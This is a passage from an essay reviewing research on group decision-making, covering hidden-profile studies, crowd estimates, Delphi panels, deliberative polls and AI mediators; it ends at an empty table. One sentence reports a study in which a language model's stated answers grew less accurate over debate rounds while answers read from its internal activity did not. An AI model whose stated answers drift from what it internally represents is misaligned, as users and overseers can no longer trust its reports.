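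Stasser and Titus tested the prediction on students at Miami University, who met in groups of four to choose a student president from three fictional candidates. Candidate A had eight positive attributes and the other two had four each. In some groups, every student read the full profiles. In others, each student saw only two of A's eight positive attributes but all four negative ones, although the four students together had all the information. The researchers warned all participants in the instructions that others might have information they lacked.

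Of the 18 groups whose members read full profiles, 83% chose candidate A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups in which the facts were divided among members. In the groups where the facts members received pointed towards candidate B, discussion raised individual members' support for B from 61% to 75%. After discussion, members of the groups with divided facts remembered more good points about the winner than before, and most of these were points that every member had read at the start. Across the experiment, a candidate who started with the support of at least three of the four members won in 30 of 31 groups.

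"Best" here means best supported by the facts the group holds, which could be misleading. Winquist and Larson avoided this limitation in *Information pooling* (1998) by using a real event. They asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked mostly about the facts every member had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected how well they decided.

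Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) meta-analyzed 65 hidden profile studies. Groups mentioned far more of the shared information than of the unique information, a difference of about two standard deviations. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the facts. This is presumably an odds ratio, so if 80% of fully informed groups succeeded, about a third of hidden profile groups would. The same paper notes that larger groups talk for longer and cover more of the shared information, but don't necessarily bring out more of the facts that only one person knows.

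Getting people to share more information is not always enough. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) reports that in one experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an AI facilitator (a system that helps to organise a live discussion) increased sharing but did not improve the final decision.

An AI mediator reads every opinion, so it could in principle pool the councillors' information, but only if they write it down. Councillors who favour the lights will mostly write down reasons for the lights, so many of the facts about the roundabout may never reach the mediator. Even if they do, a reward model that predicts each councillor's approval from that councillor's own opinion will probably give a low score to a draft that favours the roundabout.

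### Whether real dissent improves decisions

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help groups choose A, because people who disagree have more reason to go through the facts. They gave some groups information that split the members between B and C. Of those groups, 12% chose A, compared with 24% of the groups in which every member's information favoured B. The difference was not statistically significant.

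Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, ran a better test by grouping people by their actual preferences. Students in Germany chose one of four pilots for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. Participants read their partial information and recorded a preference, and the experimenters then formed groups of three with or without disagreement. All the groups knew that one candidate was clearly the best and that their decision had to be unanimous.

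| Preferences before discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All prefer the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagree, and all are wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagree, and one is right | 42 | 62% |
| Every member has all the facts | 19 | 100% |

The surprising result is in the second row, where groups whose members were all wrong did better when the members were wrong in different ways. That difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044), so it's less certain than the benefit of having a member who was right. The experimenters also couldn't assign people to groups entirely at random, because they had to work with the preferences participants happened to have.

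Schulz-Hardt and colleagues attribute the benefit of dissent mainly to more thorough discussion. Groups with dissent talked for about 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed from the start. One unanimous group ended its discussion without mentioning any facts, after its members told each other which pilot they preferred and found that they agreed.

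This supports bringing opponents together, which is the aim of bridging, but the benefit came from arguing. People who use the Habermas Machine never argue with each other, and a mediator that quickly finds wording everyone can accept might end a disagreement before it has brought out any new facts. Assigning someone to dissent seems to be a partial substitute for real disagreement. In the *Uncovering hidden profiles* experiment, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict.

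### When estimates converge

In hidden profile tasks, people exchange reasons. In other studies, participants see only one another's answers, which makes the effect of social influence easier to measure. Delphi panels also use anonymous feedback in rounds, although their members are usually experts.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich questions such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had recorded in a year. The students worked in groups of 12, answered each question five times and earned money for accurate answers. Between rounds, depending on the condition, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing. When students saw other people's answers, their estimates became more similar and they grew more confident, but the group's estimate did not become significantly more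 accurate. The true answer also became more likely to fall at the edge of the range of estimates or outside it.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reported a more hopeful result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40 to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. Each person gave an estimate and revised it twice. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts, influence made the group's average more accurate. In centralised networks, where one person's answers reached everybody, the average moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not this made it more accurate.

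The arithmetic is simple if everyone sees the same group average. Let x be a person's first estimate and w the fraction of the distance to the average that the person then moves. The group's average changes by

change in average = −cov(w, x)

so if everybody moves by the same fraction, people converge and the average stays where it was. Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets and three people guess 90, 150 and 180, which averages 140. If all three move halfway, they end at 115, 145 and 160, still averaging 140. If the person who said 90 moves only a tenth of the way, the average falls to about 133. If the stubborn one is the person who said 180, it rises to about 145. Convergence improves accuracy when the people who know more also hold their ground more firmly, and Becker and colleagues found that more accurate participants did revise their answers less.

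Everyone in the Zurich groups also had equal access to the others' answers, so the shape of the network alone can't explain the different results. The Zurich experiment had only 12 groups, which may be too few to detect a modest improvement. In both experiments, the amount of convergence is a poor guide to accuracy. In the two versions of the jar example with a stubborn guesser, the estimates end up about equally close together, but the average improves in one and gets worse in the other.

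An AI mediator that shows everyone the same draft may be closer to the centralised network. The comparison is imperfect, because the draft draws on everyone's opinion, while the person at the centre of the network gave only a personal guess. But if the model adds a false claim of its own, and the claim about empty properties could have been one, everyone in the group sees it at once.

In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) tested whether the effect that Becker and colleagues found would survive political bias, since committed partisans may be both wrong and stubborn. Republicans and Democrats answered factual questions on which the parties tend to err in different directions, then revised their answers after seeing the average answer of a few peers from their own party. Both parties became more accurate, and the gap between them narrowed. The greater agreement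 between the parties was therefore a by-product of better estimates. However, participants exchanged only numbers, so they could not share slogans or misleading arguments as they might in an ordinary political discussion.

### Politically mixed teams on Wikipedia

In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) estimated the politics of Wikipedia editors from how much each had contributed to liberal and to conservative articles, and checked the method with a survey. Teams with a balance of committed liberals and conservatives produced better articles than one-sided teams or teams of moderates. The pattern was clearest for political articles but also appeared for social issues and science. On the pages where editors discuss changes, the polarised teams had longer, more substantive debates and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules.

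This is some of the best evidence that cross-group agreement can accompany good factual writing, but it is observational, and important topics may attract both a wider range of editors and more careful work. Shi and colleagues also measured quality with an automated version of Wikipedia's grading scale, which relies on features such as length, structure and references, and an article can have many references and still be wrong. References do let people check claims, though, which participants in the 2022 mediator trials could not do.

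### When a group can recognise the right answer

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin's work helps to explain why groups do so well in some of these settings and so badly in others. Laughlin distinguished "intellective" tasks, which have an answer that people can show to be correct, from "judgmental" tasks, which don't. Most tasks fall somewhere between. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, set out four conditions for an answer to be fully demonstrable:

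1. The members agree on a system for settling the question, such as arithmetic.
2. They have enough information to solve it within that system.
3. Members who are wrong understand enough to recognise the right answer when they see it.
4. The member who is right has the ability, the motivation and the time to show them.

Laughlin and Ellis found that one correct member was usually enough for a group to solve a mathematical problem, a pattern known as "truth wins". On questions of vocabulary or general knowledge, a correct member usually needs support from another member to persuade the group. When nobody can demonstrate which answer is correct, the group tends to adopt the majority's answer.

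These rules make a large difference. Suppose each member of a group of five independently has a 30% chance of knowing the right answer.

| Correct members needed | Chance that the group gets it right |
|---|---|
| One (truth wins) | 83% |
| Two (a correct member with an ally) | 47% |
| Three (majority) | 16% |

The members' knowledge is the same in every row. Discussion raises the chance of a correct answer from 30% to 83% when someone who knows the answer can demonstrate it. If nobody can demonstrate the answer, the group does worse than a randomly chosen member, as Condorcet's reasoning implies whenever people are wrong more often than right.

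Stasser and Titus considered choosing a student president a judgmental task, because no accepted system says how to weigh a candidate's views on dormitories against good grades. Seven of their groups found the best candidate even though the facts were divided among members, and each of those groups had at least two members who already preferred that candidate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told their groups that a best answer existed, which partly met the first condition, and groups with a single correct member then succeeded 62% of the time. Wikipedia's editors have an agreed system in the rules about sources, and months or years to use it. Participants in the estimation experiments couldn't demonstrate anything, so at best they benefited because well-informed people tend to change their answers less.

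The Habermas Machine meets these conditions poorly. A participant who knows that a draft is wrong can't demonstrate the error to the other members. They can only write a private critique of a few sentences, which goes to a language model meant to produce a next draft that the members will approve. Vague wording makes errors even harder to demonstrate, because no member can show that "some measures may be appropriate" is mistaken.

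If nobody in the group can check a factual claim, the group's approval mostly reflects its members' prior beliefs and the appeal of the text. That approval is weak evidence for the claim unless those beliefs came from separate and reasonably good sources. Some claims are easy to check. For example, one councillor could settle how many collisions happened at the junction last year by showing the others the police records. But before they vote, the councillors can't test a forecast of how many collisions a roundabout would prevent. Even if they all approve the same figure, they would need evidence from similar junctions to know whether to believe it.

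## Whether convergence in Delphi panels brings accuracy

Nobody can check in advance how many collisions a new roundabout will prevent, so a council that wants a figure may ask several experts. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the years after the Second World War, is a way of questioning experts in rounds without bringing them together. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave its purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. Researchers have long argued over whether the method achieves both reliability and consensus, or only consensus.

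A typical exercise has four steps:

1. A facilitator sends every expert the same question, and each one answers privately on a questionnaire.
2. The facilitator summarises the answers and sends the summary to everyone without names. It usually gives the median and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers.
3. The experts answer again. As Helmer-Hirschberg described in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967), those outside the middle half must defend their answers or reconsider them.
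4. After the last round, the facilitator takes the median or mean as the group's answer.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) explained that anonymity reduces the influence of dominant individuals, controlled feedback keeps out irrelevant talk, and a statistical summary reduces the pressure to conform, because the group can have an answer even if its members still disagree. In practice, facilitators often repeat the rounds until they consider the spread of answers small enough. The critique round of the Habermas Machine has a similar structure, but participants respond to a drafted text instead of a median.

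RAND's first panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They estimated how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and later rounds narrowed the range to 167–360. The attack never happened, so nobody learned which estimate was closest.

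### How a panel can converge on a wrong figure

In a hypothetical Delphi panel, five traffic engineers estimate how many collisions a roundabout would prevent over five years. The true figure, which they will learn only later, is 26. In each new round, every engineer moves their estimate halfway towards the previous round's median.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | 4 | 8 | 10 |
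| Engineer B | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Engineer C | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Engineer D | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| Engineer E | 28 | 20 | 16 |
| Median | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Highest minus lowest | 24 | 12 | 6 |

The range shrinks by three quarters, but the median stays at less than half the true figure. If people only move towards the median, nobody crosses it, so it doesn't change. Engineer E started within 2 of the true figure and ended 10 away from it. E's first answer was outside the middle half of the answers, so E would have had to defend it in writing, while C, who was off by 14, would not.

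That defence could still correct the estimate. If E sends round the records of a similar junction, and C and D both move up to 24, the median rises to 24. But this only works if E has evidence that the others can recognise as good and the facilitator passes it on.

### RAND's experiments with known answers

In 1968, Dalkey's team tested the method on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students didn't know the answers to the questions but could estimate them, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Between rounds, the students saw the group's median and quartiles. Across 220 questions, the second median was more accurate than the first on 89, less accurate on 51 and unchanged on 80. When the median changed, it moved closer to the truth 64% of the time.

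Second thoughts alone don't seem to explain this. In two experiments, Dalkey had students answer twice without feedback. In one, the medians improved on nine questions and got worse on nine. In the other, they improved on four and got worse on seven.

To explain the gain in accuracy, Dalkey distinguished "holdouts", who kept their first answer, from "swingers", who changed it. Holdouts tended to be more accurate from the start, so the group's average improved when the swingers moved towards it, as it did almost fifty years later in experiments by Becker and colleagues. The swingers' movement accounted for only part of the gain, and Dalkey suspected that feedback also brought out knowledge people had not used in the first round.

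Students' answers moved toward the group's median much more strongly than toward the true answer. How far an answer moved depended mainly on its distance from the median and only slightly on its distance from the true answer. When a group's first median was already very accurate, feedback tended to make it less accurate.

Dalkey also tested whether agreement is a sign of accuracy. In the first round, the typical error grew in proportion to the spread of answers, so agreement was a sign of accuracy on average, though the link was weak for any single question (a correlation of 0.26). After feedback, groups were further from the truth than first-round groups with the same spread. For example, the five engineers' error is 14 in both the first and third rounds, but their range falls from 24 to 6, so anyone who judges the likely error from the range will be far too confident by the end. Dalkey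 concluded that "too much convergence has occurred" and proposed telling each person only where they ranked in the group, which would give them a reason to reconsider without giving them a median to aim at.

The participants were students answering almanac questions, and the gains were small. Still, this is direct evidence that anonymous feedback can improve a group's estimate, and that judging the improvement by the amount of convergence would overstate it.

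### Sackman's case against Delphi

Sackman (1974), a researcher at RAND, recommended in *Delphi Assessment* that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi. He had examined about 150 studies and called the consensus they reported "specious". He argued that once panelists know the median, they have in effect been told the "correct" answer, and that anyone who holds out risks putting the others through another tedious round.

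Sackman compared this with an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. Sherif put people in a dark room with a point of light, which appears to drift because the eye has nothing to compare it with. When they said aloud how far the light had moved, their answers converged within a few rounds, even though it had not moved.

Sackman also cites an example closer to a Delphi question, in which McGregor (1938) asked people to predict how many members the Communist Party of the United States would have in 1936. Among people who had no information, the middle half of predictions ranged from 100,000 to a million. Among those who saw the correct numbers for earlier years, the middle half ranged from 33,000 to 38,000. When McGregor gave the uninformed group numbers that were five times too large, the middle half of their new predictions ranged from 160,000 to 180,000. Correct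 and incorrect numbers both produced close agreement, so an observer could not have told from the spread alone which group had the correct ones.

Sackman also doubted that panelists thought very hard. While serving on one panel, Sackman took 65 minutes to answer 207 questions, or about 19 seconds each. In 1952 Helmer published the results of a seven-person panel that converged, after four rounds, on the forecast that Adlai Stevenson would win that year's presidential election, which Dwight Eisenhower won easily.

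All this shows that panels can agree for bad reasons, but it doesn't explain why Dalkey's medians improved more often than they got worse. Unlike Sherif's subjects, Dalkey's students had some knowledge to share, and those who knew more tended to change their answers less. Sackman's argument is stronger for forecasts such as when robot services will be in "widespread use", because panelists can interpret that phrase in so many ways that even afterwards nobody can say who was right.

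### Delphi compared with other methods

Woudenberg's review *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991) came close to Sackman's view. It found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements, and concluded that panels reach consensus mainly because the feedback of group statistics pressures members to conform.

A later review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), was more favourable. Rowe and Wright counted how often Delphi had outperformed other methods in experiments.

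| Comparison | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical groups (independent answers combined without any feedback) | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary groups whose members interact freely | 5 | 1 | 2 |

They found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. The first row is the most relevant to convergence because members of a statistical group don't converge. If feedback only made people conform, Delphi should not have beaten statistical groups 12 times to 2. But the count doesn't show how large the advantage was, and some of the studies were small. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that researchers often failed to describe the conditions of their tests, making it hard to tell which part of the method helps.

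Rowe and Wright also warned that laboratory versions differ from the original concept. *Delphi* (1991) mentions one difference in how much the panelists know about the subject. This could bias the results either way, because experts may have better reasons to exchange than students do, but may also share training that leads them to the same mistake.

*Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2011), one of the more careful comparisons, tested the four methods on 227 people, with 11 groups for each method and ten factual questions that asked for percentages. In a nominal group, people write down their estimates, discuss them and then estimate again in private. In a prediction market, they trade contracts whose prices reflect how likely they think an answer is. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the methods. Delphi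 beat face-to-face meetings on two questions and matched them on the other eight, and was more accurate than a simple average of independent estimates. The task was not a hidden profile, so the study can't show how well Delphi would work on one.

Participants' opinions of the methods did not follow this order. They preferred talking in person to communicating by computer, and considered the face-to-face and nominal groups highly cooperative and effective. Dalkey, however, reported from experience that groups accept Delphi results more readily than a consensus reached by more direct discussion, but also remarked that systematic procedures give the outcome "an air of objectivity" that may be spurious. People can prefer one procedure and trust the results of another, and neither reaction shows which procedure is more accurate.

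### Whether reasons help people change their minds for the better

If panelists see only a median, they can't tell whether the majority knows something they don't. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, argued that facilitators should collect panelists' detailed reasoning and feed it back to the panel, because that reasoning gives the best clue to the truth. They also thought panelists tend to give other people's views too little weight.

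In one of the early RAND experiments, students whose answers fell outside the middle half wrote down their reasons, and the team summarised them for the whole group. Dalkey found no gain in accuracy from this feedback over a control group. But the reasons were only opinions, and none of the experiments fed back hard information, as police records would be for the engineers.

Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, using a model of opinion change first developed for people forecasting Australian rules football. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about near-future events. Each person gave an answer and a reason, then saw 6 to 18 answers, with reasons, from earlier participants. The experimenters always chose these so that two thirds contradicted the person's own answer, whether it was right or wrong. The majority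 view therefore gave no clue to the right answer, and only the quality of the reasons could guide people towards it.

People changed at most about one answer in ten, and roughly as many changes were for the worse as for the better. Larger groups and more varied reasons did not make the changes more accurate. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, but their initial confidence made no significant difference.

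These results can also be read more encouragingly. On eight of the ten questions, most people were right at the start, so there were fewer wrong answers to correct. If 700 out of 1,000 first answers are right, and 50 change from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, then 17% of the wrong answers change but only 7% of the right ones. People who were wrong therefore probably changed their answers more readily, much as Dalkey's swingers did. In a real panel, the majority would have supported the right answer on most of these questions, so its influence would have improved accuracy, except on questions that most people got wrong, where it would have reduced accuracy.

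The small number of changes contrasts with the strong pull of the median in Dalkey's experiments. One likely reason is that people can adjust a numerical estimate slightly, but can change a yes only to a no. A statement drafted by an AI mediator is more like a numerical estimate, because its wording can change by degrees.

Panelists' answers may also converge without the panelists changing their minds. The research summary *the delphi technique as forecasting* (2014) mentions a study that measured agreement after the exercise ended and found little increase. This suggests that panelists had adjusted their answers to fit the group without being persuaded.

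### Panels that do not have to agree

Many published Delphi studies treat consensus as the result. *Defining consensus* (Diamond et al., 2014) reviewed 100 Delphi studies and found that 98 set out to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. The most common definition was a percentage of panelists who agree, with a median threshold of 75%. In medicine, for example, a panel may recommend a treatment guideline once three quarters of its members support it. A panel can meet such a threshold even when its members share the same error.

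Forecasting textbooks tend to set a loose standard for agreement. OTexts' *The Delphi method* says that rounds continue until the spread of forecasts is satisfactory, and that experts need not all arrive at the same figure. Dropping the target for agreement altogether would remove one reason for holdouts to give in.

Hanea and colleagues described the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") in 2017. Experts first look into the question and make private estimates. They then see one another's figures and discuss them with a facilitator, who tries to bring out evidence and clear up differences in how people understood the question. Finally, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. They can give more weight to experts who have done well on test questions.

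In the roundabout example, E could explain the records from the other junction, and D could ask whether its traffic was comparable. If A remained unconvinced and stayed at 4, that estimate would count in the average and nobody would have to persuade A to change it. The experts may still move their estimates closer together after seeing the first ones, so the protocol doesn't make their final answers independent. But its organisers have no reason to keep asking until the experts agree.

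### Panels made of language models

A panel of human experts can take months and cost a lot, so several teams have replaced the experts with language models that play different roles. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, checked one such system against known answers. They took published success rates of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, hid one rate at a time, and asked a panel to estimate it from the others. Each panel had five personas, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, all running on the same model.

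The panels' estimates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in 2025, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true success rates. They were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for a rule that always guesses the average of the other results. However, this test used only one round, so feedback and convergence cannot explain the accuracy.

Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they compared the models with human experts on the risks of ransomware, where nobody knows the true figures. In the first round, different personas on the same model gave estimates 2.4 points apart on average, and feedback reduced this to 0.5. The same persona on two different models started 4.8 points apart and was still 4.4 points apart after feedback. The personas therefore converged on their own model's usual answer. When two panels each agree to within half a point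 but differ from each other by more than four, agreement within a panel is very weak evidence of which is closer to the truth.

A Delphi panel may look more diverse than it is when one model plays every expert. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel in which copies of one small model played 50 experts with 40 professional roles, from economists to policy analysts. The paper credits the variety of roles with making the forecasts more accurate. But in another comparison, when Lorenz and Fritz replaced their specialists with five identical "superforecasters", the estimates changed by only two or three points. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) also points out that a model's prior information remains largely opaque, which makes it hard to find out what the copies have in common.

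More rounds can reduce accuracy. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), copies of a model debated factual questions. One model's stated answers became less accurate in later rounds, but the answers that researchers read from its internal activity did not.

Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and from disagreement between models, not from the final spread. This is sensible, but different models can make the same mistake. In the ransomware study, the briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay spend an average of $550,000. The question was meant to be about the amount paid by victims who pay, but its wording was ambiguous. On both models, four of the five personas started by multiplying the two numbers, which gives $165,000, the average over all victims. Comparing the two models would not have exposed the misreading. Lorenz and Fritz traced it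 by reading the panelists' written reasoning. After they clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human experts' median.

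## What participants in deliberative polls learn

Like the IDEA protocol, a deliberative poll surveys the same people before and after a discussion and doesn't ask them to agree. But the participants are ordinary citizens, and they usually spend a weekend reading, arguing and questioning experts. The political scientist James Fishkin started these polls to find out what the public would think about an issue if people knew more and had thought harder. The surveys often include factual questions, so researchers can check whether participants ended up better informed, which they couldn't do in the trials of the Habermas Machine.

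### How the first poll worked

The first deliberative poll took place in Manchester in April 1994, and its subject was crime. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002), in *Considered Opinions*, describe how they ran it:

1. They drew a random sample of British voters and interviewed 869 of them, a response rate of 74%.
2. They invited these people to a weekend in Manchester, with expenses and £50. In the end, 301 came.
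3. Participants received a booklet that set out the main proposals on crime, with arguments for and against each. The Independent newspaper drafted it.
4. Participants spent five and a half hours in 20 small groups. The organisers assigned people to groups at random, and trained moderators made sure that competing arguments got a hearing.
5. They spent another five hours putting questions from the groups to experts and to MPs from the three main parties.
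6. At the end, each person filled in the same questionnaire as at the start.

Organisers of deliberative polls don't ask participants for a joint statement. According to *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022), they also discourage votes and shows of hands during the discussions, because these could push a group towards agreement. The polls take a lot of time and money. Tessler and colleagues describe them as strong on equality and careful discussion but difficult to extend to very large groups, which is one reason for their interest in AI mediators.

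### What people in Manchester learned

The questionnaire included eight statements that participants marked as true or false. Four were about crime and the law, and four were about British politics in general. "Don't know" scored the same as a wrong answer.

| Statement | Correct answer | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts can sentence a murderer to death | False | 85% | 80% |
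| Britain has the largest prison population in Western Europe | True | 50% | 80% |
| Britain has more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined | True | 20% | 58% |
| A local magistrate's court can hold a jury trial | False | 58% | 68% |
| Parliament has about 100 members | False | 69% | 67% |
| The longest time between general elections is four years | False | 27% | 25% |
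| Britain elects MPs by proportional representation | False | 55% | 55% |
| Nobody can be on the electoral register in two places | False | 18% | 14% |

After a weekend of deliberation about crime, participants' average score on the four legal questions rose from 53% to 71%, while their scores on politics hardly changed. Almost all of the gain came from the two questions about prisons. Slightly fewer participants knew after the weekend than before it that British courts could not sentence a murderer to death. The significance tests were one-sided, for gains only, so they could not have detected this fall.

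Both prison facts suggest that Britain was already locking up a lot of people. Participants were less keen on sending offenders to prison after deliberating, and Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell think that such facts made supporters of harsher punishment hesitate. That is a reasonable response to true information, but a supporter of prison might ask whether participants also learned how many crimes prisoners would have committed if free. A few quiz questions can show that people learned some relevant facts, but not that they learned a fair selection of them.

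### Problems with measuring knowledge

Guessing can distort the results in either direction. If everyone who doesn't know the answer to a true-or-false question guesses, half of the guesses will be right. A share k of people who know the answer then produces a score of

p = k + (1 − k) / 2

so a rise from 50% to 80% would mean that real knowledge had risen from zero to 60%, and the quiz would have hidden half of the learning. The opposite happens if people become readier to guess. Suppose 20 people in 100 know the answer about life sentences and the other 80 answer "don't know". If all 80 guess the next time, about 40 will be right, and the score rises from 20% to 60% although nobody has learned anything. The actual rise was from 20% to 58%.

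This is an extreme case, and the politics questions are some evidence against it, because a general willingness to guess should have raised those scores too. But a weekend of talking about crime might have made people more willing to guess only about crime.

Another worry is that participants may have become more inclined to agree with any statement. Both large gains were on the only two true statements in the quiz, and of the six false ones, scores fell on four, stayed the same on one and rose on one. But the falls were all about five points or less, compared with rises of 30 and 38 points on the true statements, so this tendency probably explains only a small part of the gain.

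The scoring also makes it hard to say whether the weekend corrected misperceptions. A person who believed that Britain had few prisoners and a person who had no idea both scored zero. If the people who learned the answer were mainly those who had no idea, the poll filled gaps in knowledge but changed few false beliefs. Correcting a false belief is probably harder, and it matters more when opposed camps share the belief.

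Self-selection also affects the results. On five of the eight questions, people who came to Manchester were already 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to know the answer than people who were interviewed but stayed at home. This probably reduced the measured gain, since someone who already knows an answer can't learn it. It also means the poll is a better guide to what fairly well-informed volunteers learn than to what everyone would learn.

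The Manchester poll had no control group, so some of the gain could have come from the news in the weeks between the surveys. Organisers can check for this by questioning similar people who don't attend and subtracting any change in their scores from the participants' gain. If participants improved by 18 points and the control group by 3, organisers would attribute 15 points to the event.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, an event that brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. Participants' policy views became much less polarised, and they disliked the opposing party much less. The study had a control group, which makes it more likely that the weekend caused these changes. But the main findings are about attitudes and feelings, and people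 can come to dislike each other less without learning more about the issues.

### Whether people change their minds because of what they learn

Participants in deliberative polls often change their opinions. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* cites Fishkin's figures for nine national polls, in which 72% of 58 measures of policy attitudes changed significantly. It also reports that participants in an Australian poll on whether the country should become a republic learned a lot, and that this learning drove the change in their opinions.

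In Manchester, people with higher scores on the final quiz changed their opinions more on four of five groups of policies, including punishment and police powers. Someone who got seven questions right moved roughly 8 to 10% of the scale further than someone who got none right. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell used the final score because people who started with high scores had little room to improve. But a high final score can mean that someone knew the answers all along, so the result is only indirect evidence that learning changed people's minds.

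Compared with a control group, participants in a deliberative poll held across the European Union became more liberal on immigration, greener on climate change and more favourable to the EU. Sanders, a political scientist at the University of Essex, tested five possible explanations for these shifts, including gains in knowledge and pressure to conform within small groups, and found none satisfactory.

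Some changes of opinion in Manchester may have had little to do with good evidence. Participants rated the effectiveness of six measures for reducing crime on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average rating for reducing unemployment and poverty fell from 3.10 to 2.35. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell report that in many discussions people talked about well-off people who commit crimes and poor people who don't. Such examples are true, but they are weak evidence about whether less unemployment would mean less crime, just as a few healthy lifelong smokers are weak evidence about whether smoking is dangerous. The effect of unemployment on crime is an empirical question, and the survey could not show whether participants had moved closer to the right answer.

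### Learning without agreeing

If discussion mostly worked through social pressure, members of a group should become more alike. Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked for this in 21 deliberative polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 pairs of a group and an issue. They put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated two numbers for each pair:

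homogenisation = spread of opinions before − spread of opinions after

polarisation = how far the group's average moved towards the nearer end of the scale

The spread is the standard deviation. A group with an average of 0.6 polarises if its average rises to 0.7 and moderates if it falls to 0.55.

Opinions within the group became more alike in 59.5% of the pairs, but the spread shrank by only 0.013 on average. In one of the paper's examples, 20 people have opinions ranging from 0.2 to 1. If one person at the bottom moves up by 0.1 and one at the top moves down by 0.1, the spread falls by 0.015, slightly more than that average. Groups polarised in 45.4% of the pairs, but more often they moved slightly towards the middle.

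Luskin, Sood and colleagues infer from the lack of a pattern of convergence or polarisation that participants were mostly weighing the merits of the arguments. They argue that social pressure should usually make groups converge and become more extreme, whereas there is no obvious reason for good arguments to do either. The lack of a pattern could also mean that people answered more or less at random, but average opinion shifted by 0.092 per issue, which is too much for random answers to explain easily. The evidence is still indirect, because they judge opinions against what people would think with unlimited information and reflection, which nobody can observe, and a group could avoid both convergence and polarisation while learning nothing true.

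The Manchester results on punishment show that participants' opinions can diverge even as they learn. After the weekend, far more participants knew the two facts about prisons, so they agreed more on those facts. But the spread of their opinions about punishment grew from 0.157 to 0.180, and grew within 15 of the 20 small groups. A measure that rewarded agreement on policy would have counted this as a failure, but many people had learned the same facts and drawn different conclusions, as one would expect on a question that involves values as well as facts.

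### Common statements compared with secret ballots

Participants in deliberative polls aren't asked to reach agreement, so the polls don't show what would happen if they were. Luskin, Sood and colleagues suspect that pressure to agree gets in the way of weighing the merits. *Deliberation and Civic Virtue* (Grönlund, Setälä and Herne, 2008) describes a Finnish experiment from November 2006 that tested something close to this. The question was whether Finland should build a sixth nuclear power plant.

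The organisers wrote to 2,500 randomly chosen voters in the Turku region. Of these, 592 returned a survey, 244 volunteered and 135 took part, in return for a €100 gift voucher. At the one-day event, participants first took a quiz with ten questions about energy, such as where Finland would store its nuclear waste, and five about politics in general. They then read briefing material and spent two hours listening to and questioning a panel of two supporters and two opponents of nuclear power. Finally, they talked for three hours in 12 randomly assigned groups of 10 to 13 people.

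Six of the groups then decided the question by secret ballot. The other six wrote a common statement, using a fixed procedure designed by the researchers to avoid extreme group pressure. Members of these groups looked for viewpoints and facts that they could all accept as part of the decision, but they didn't have to agree on whether to build the plant. This stage was scheduled to last an hour and a half. The researchers then collected the briefing material, and everyone took the quiz again.

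| Average number of correct answers | Secret ballot: before | Secret ballot: after | Common statement: before | Common statement: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
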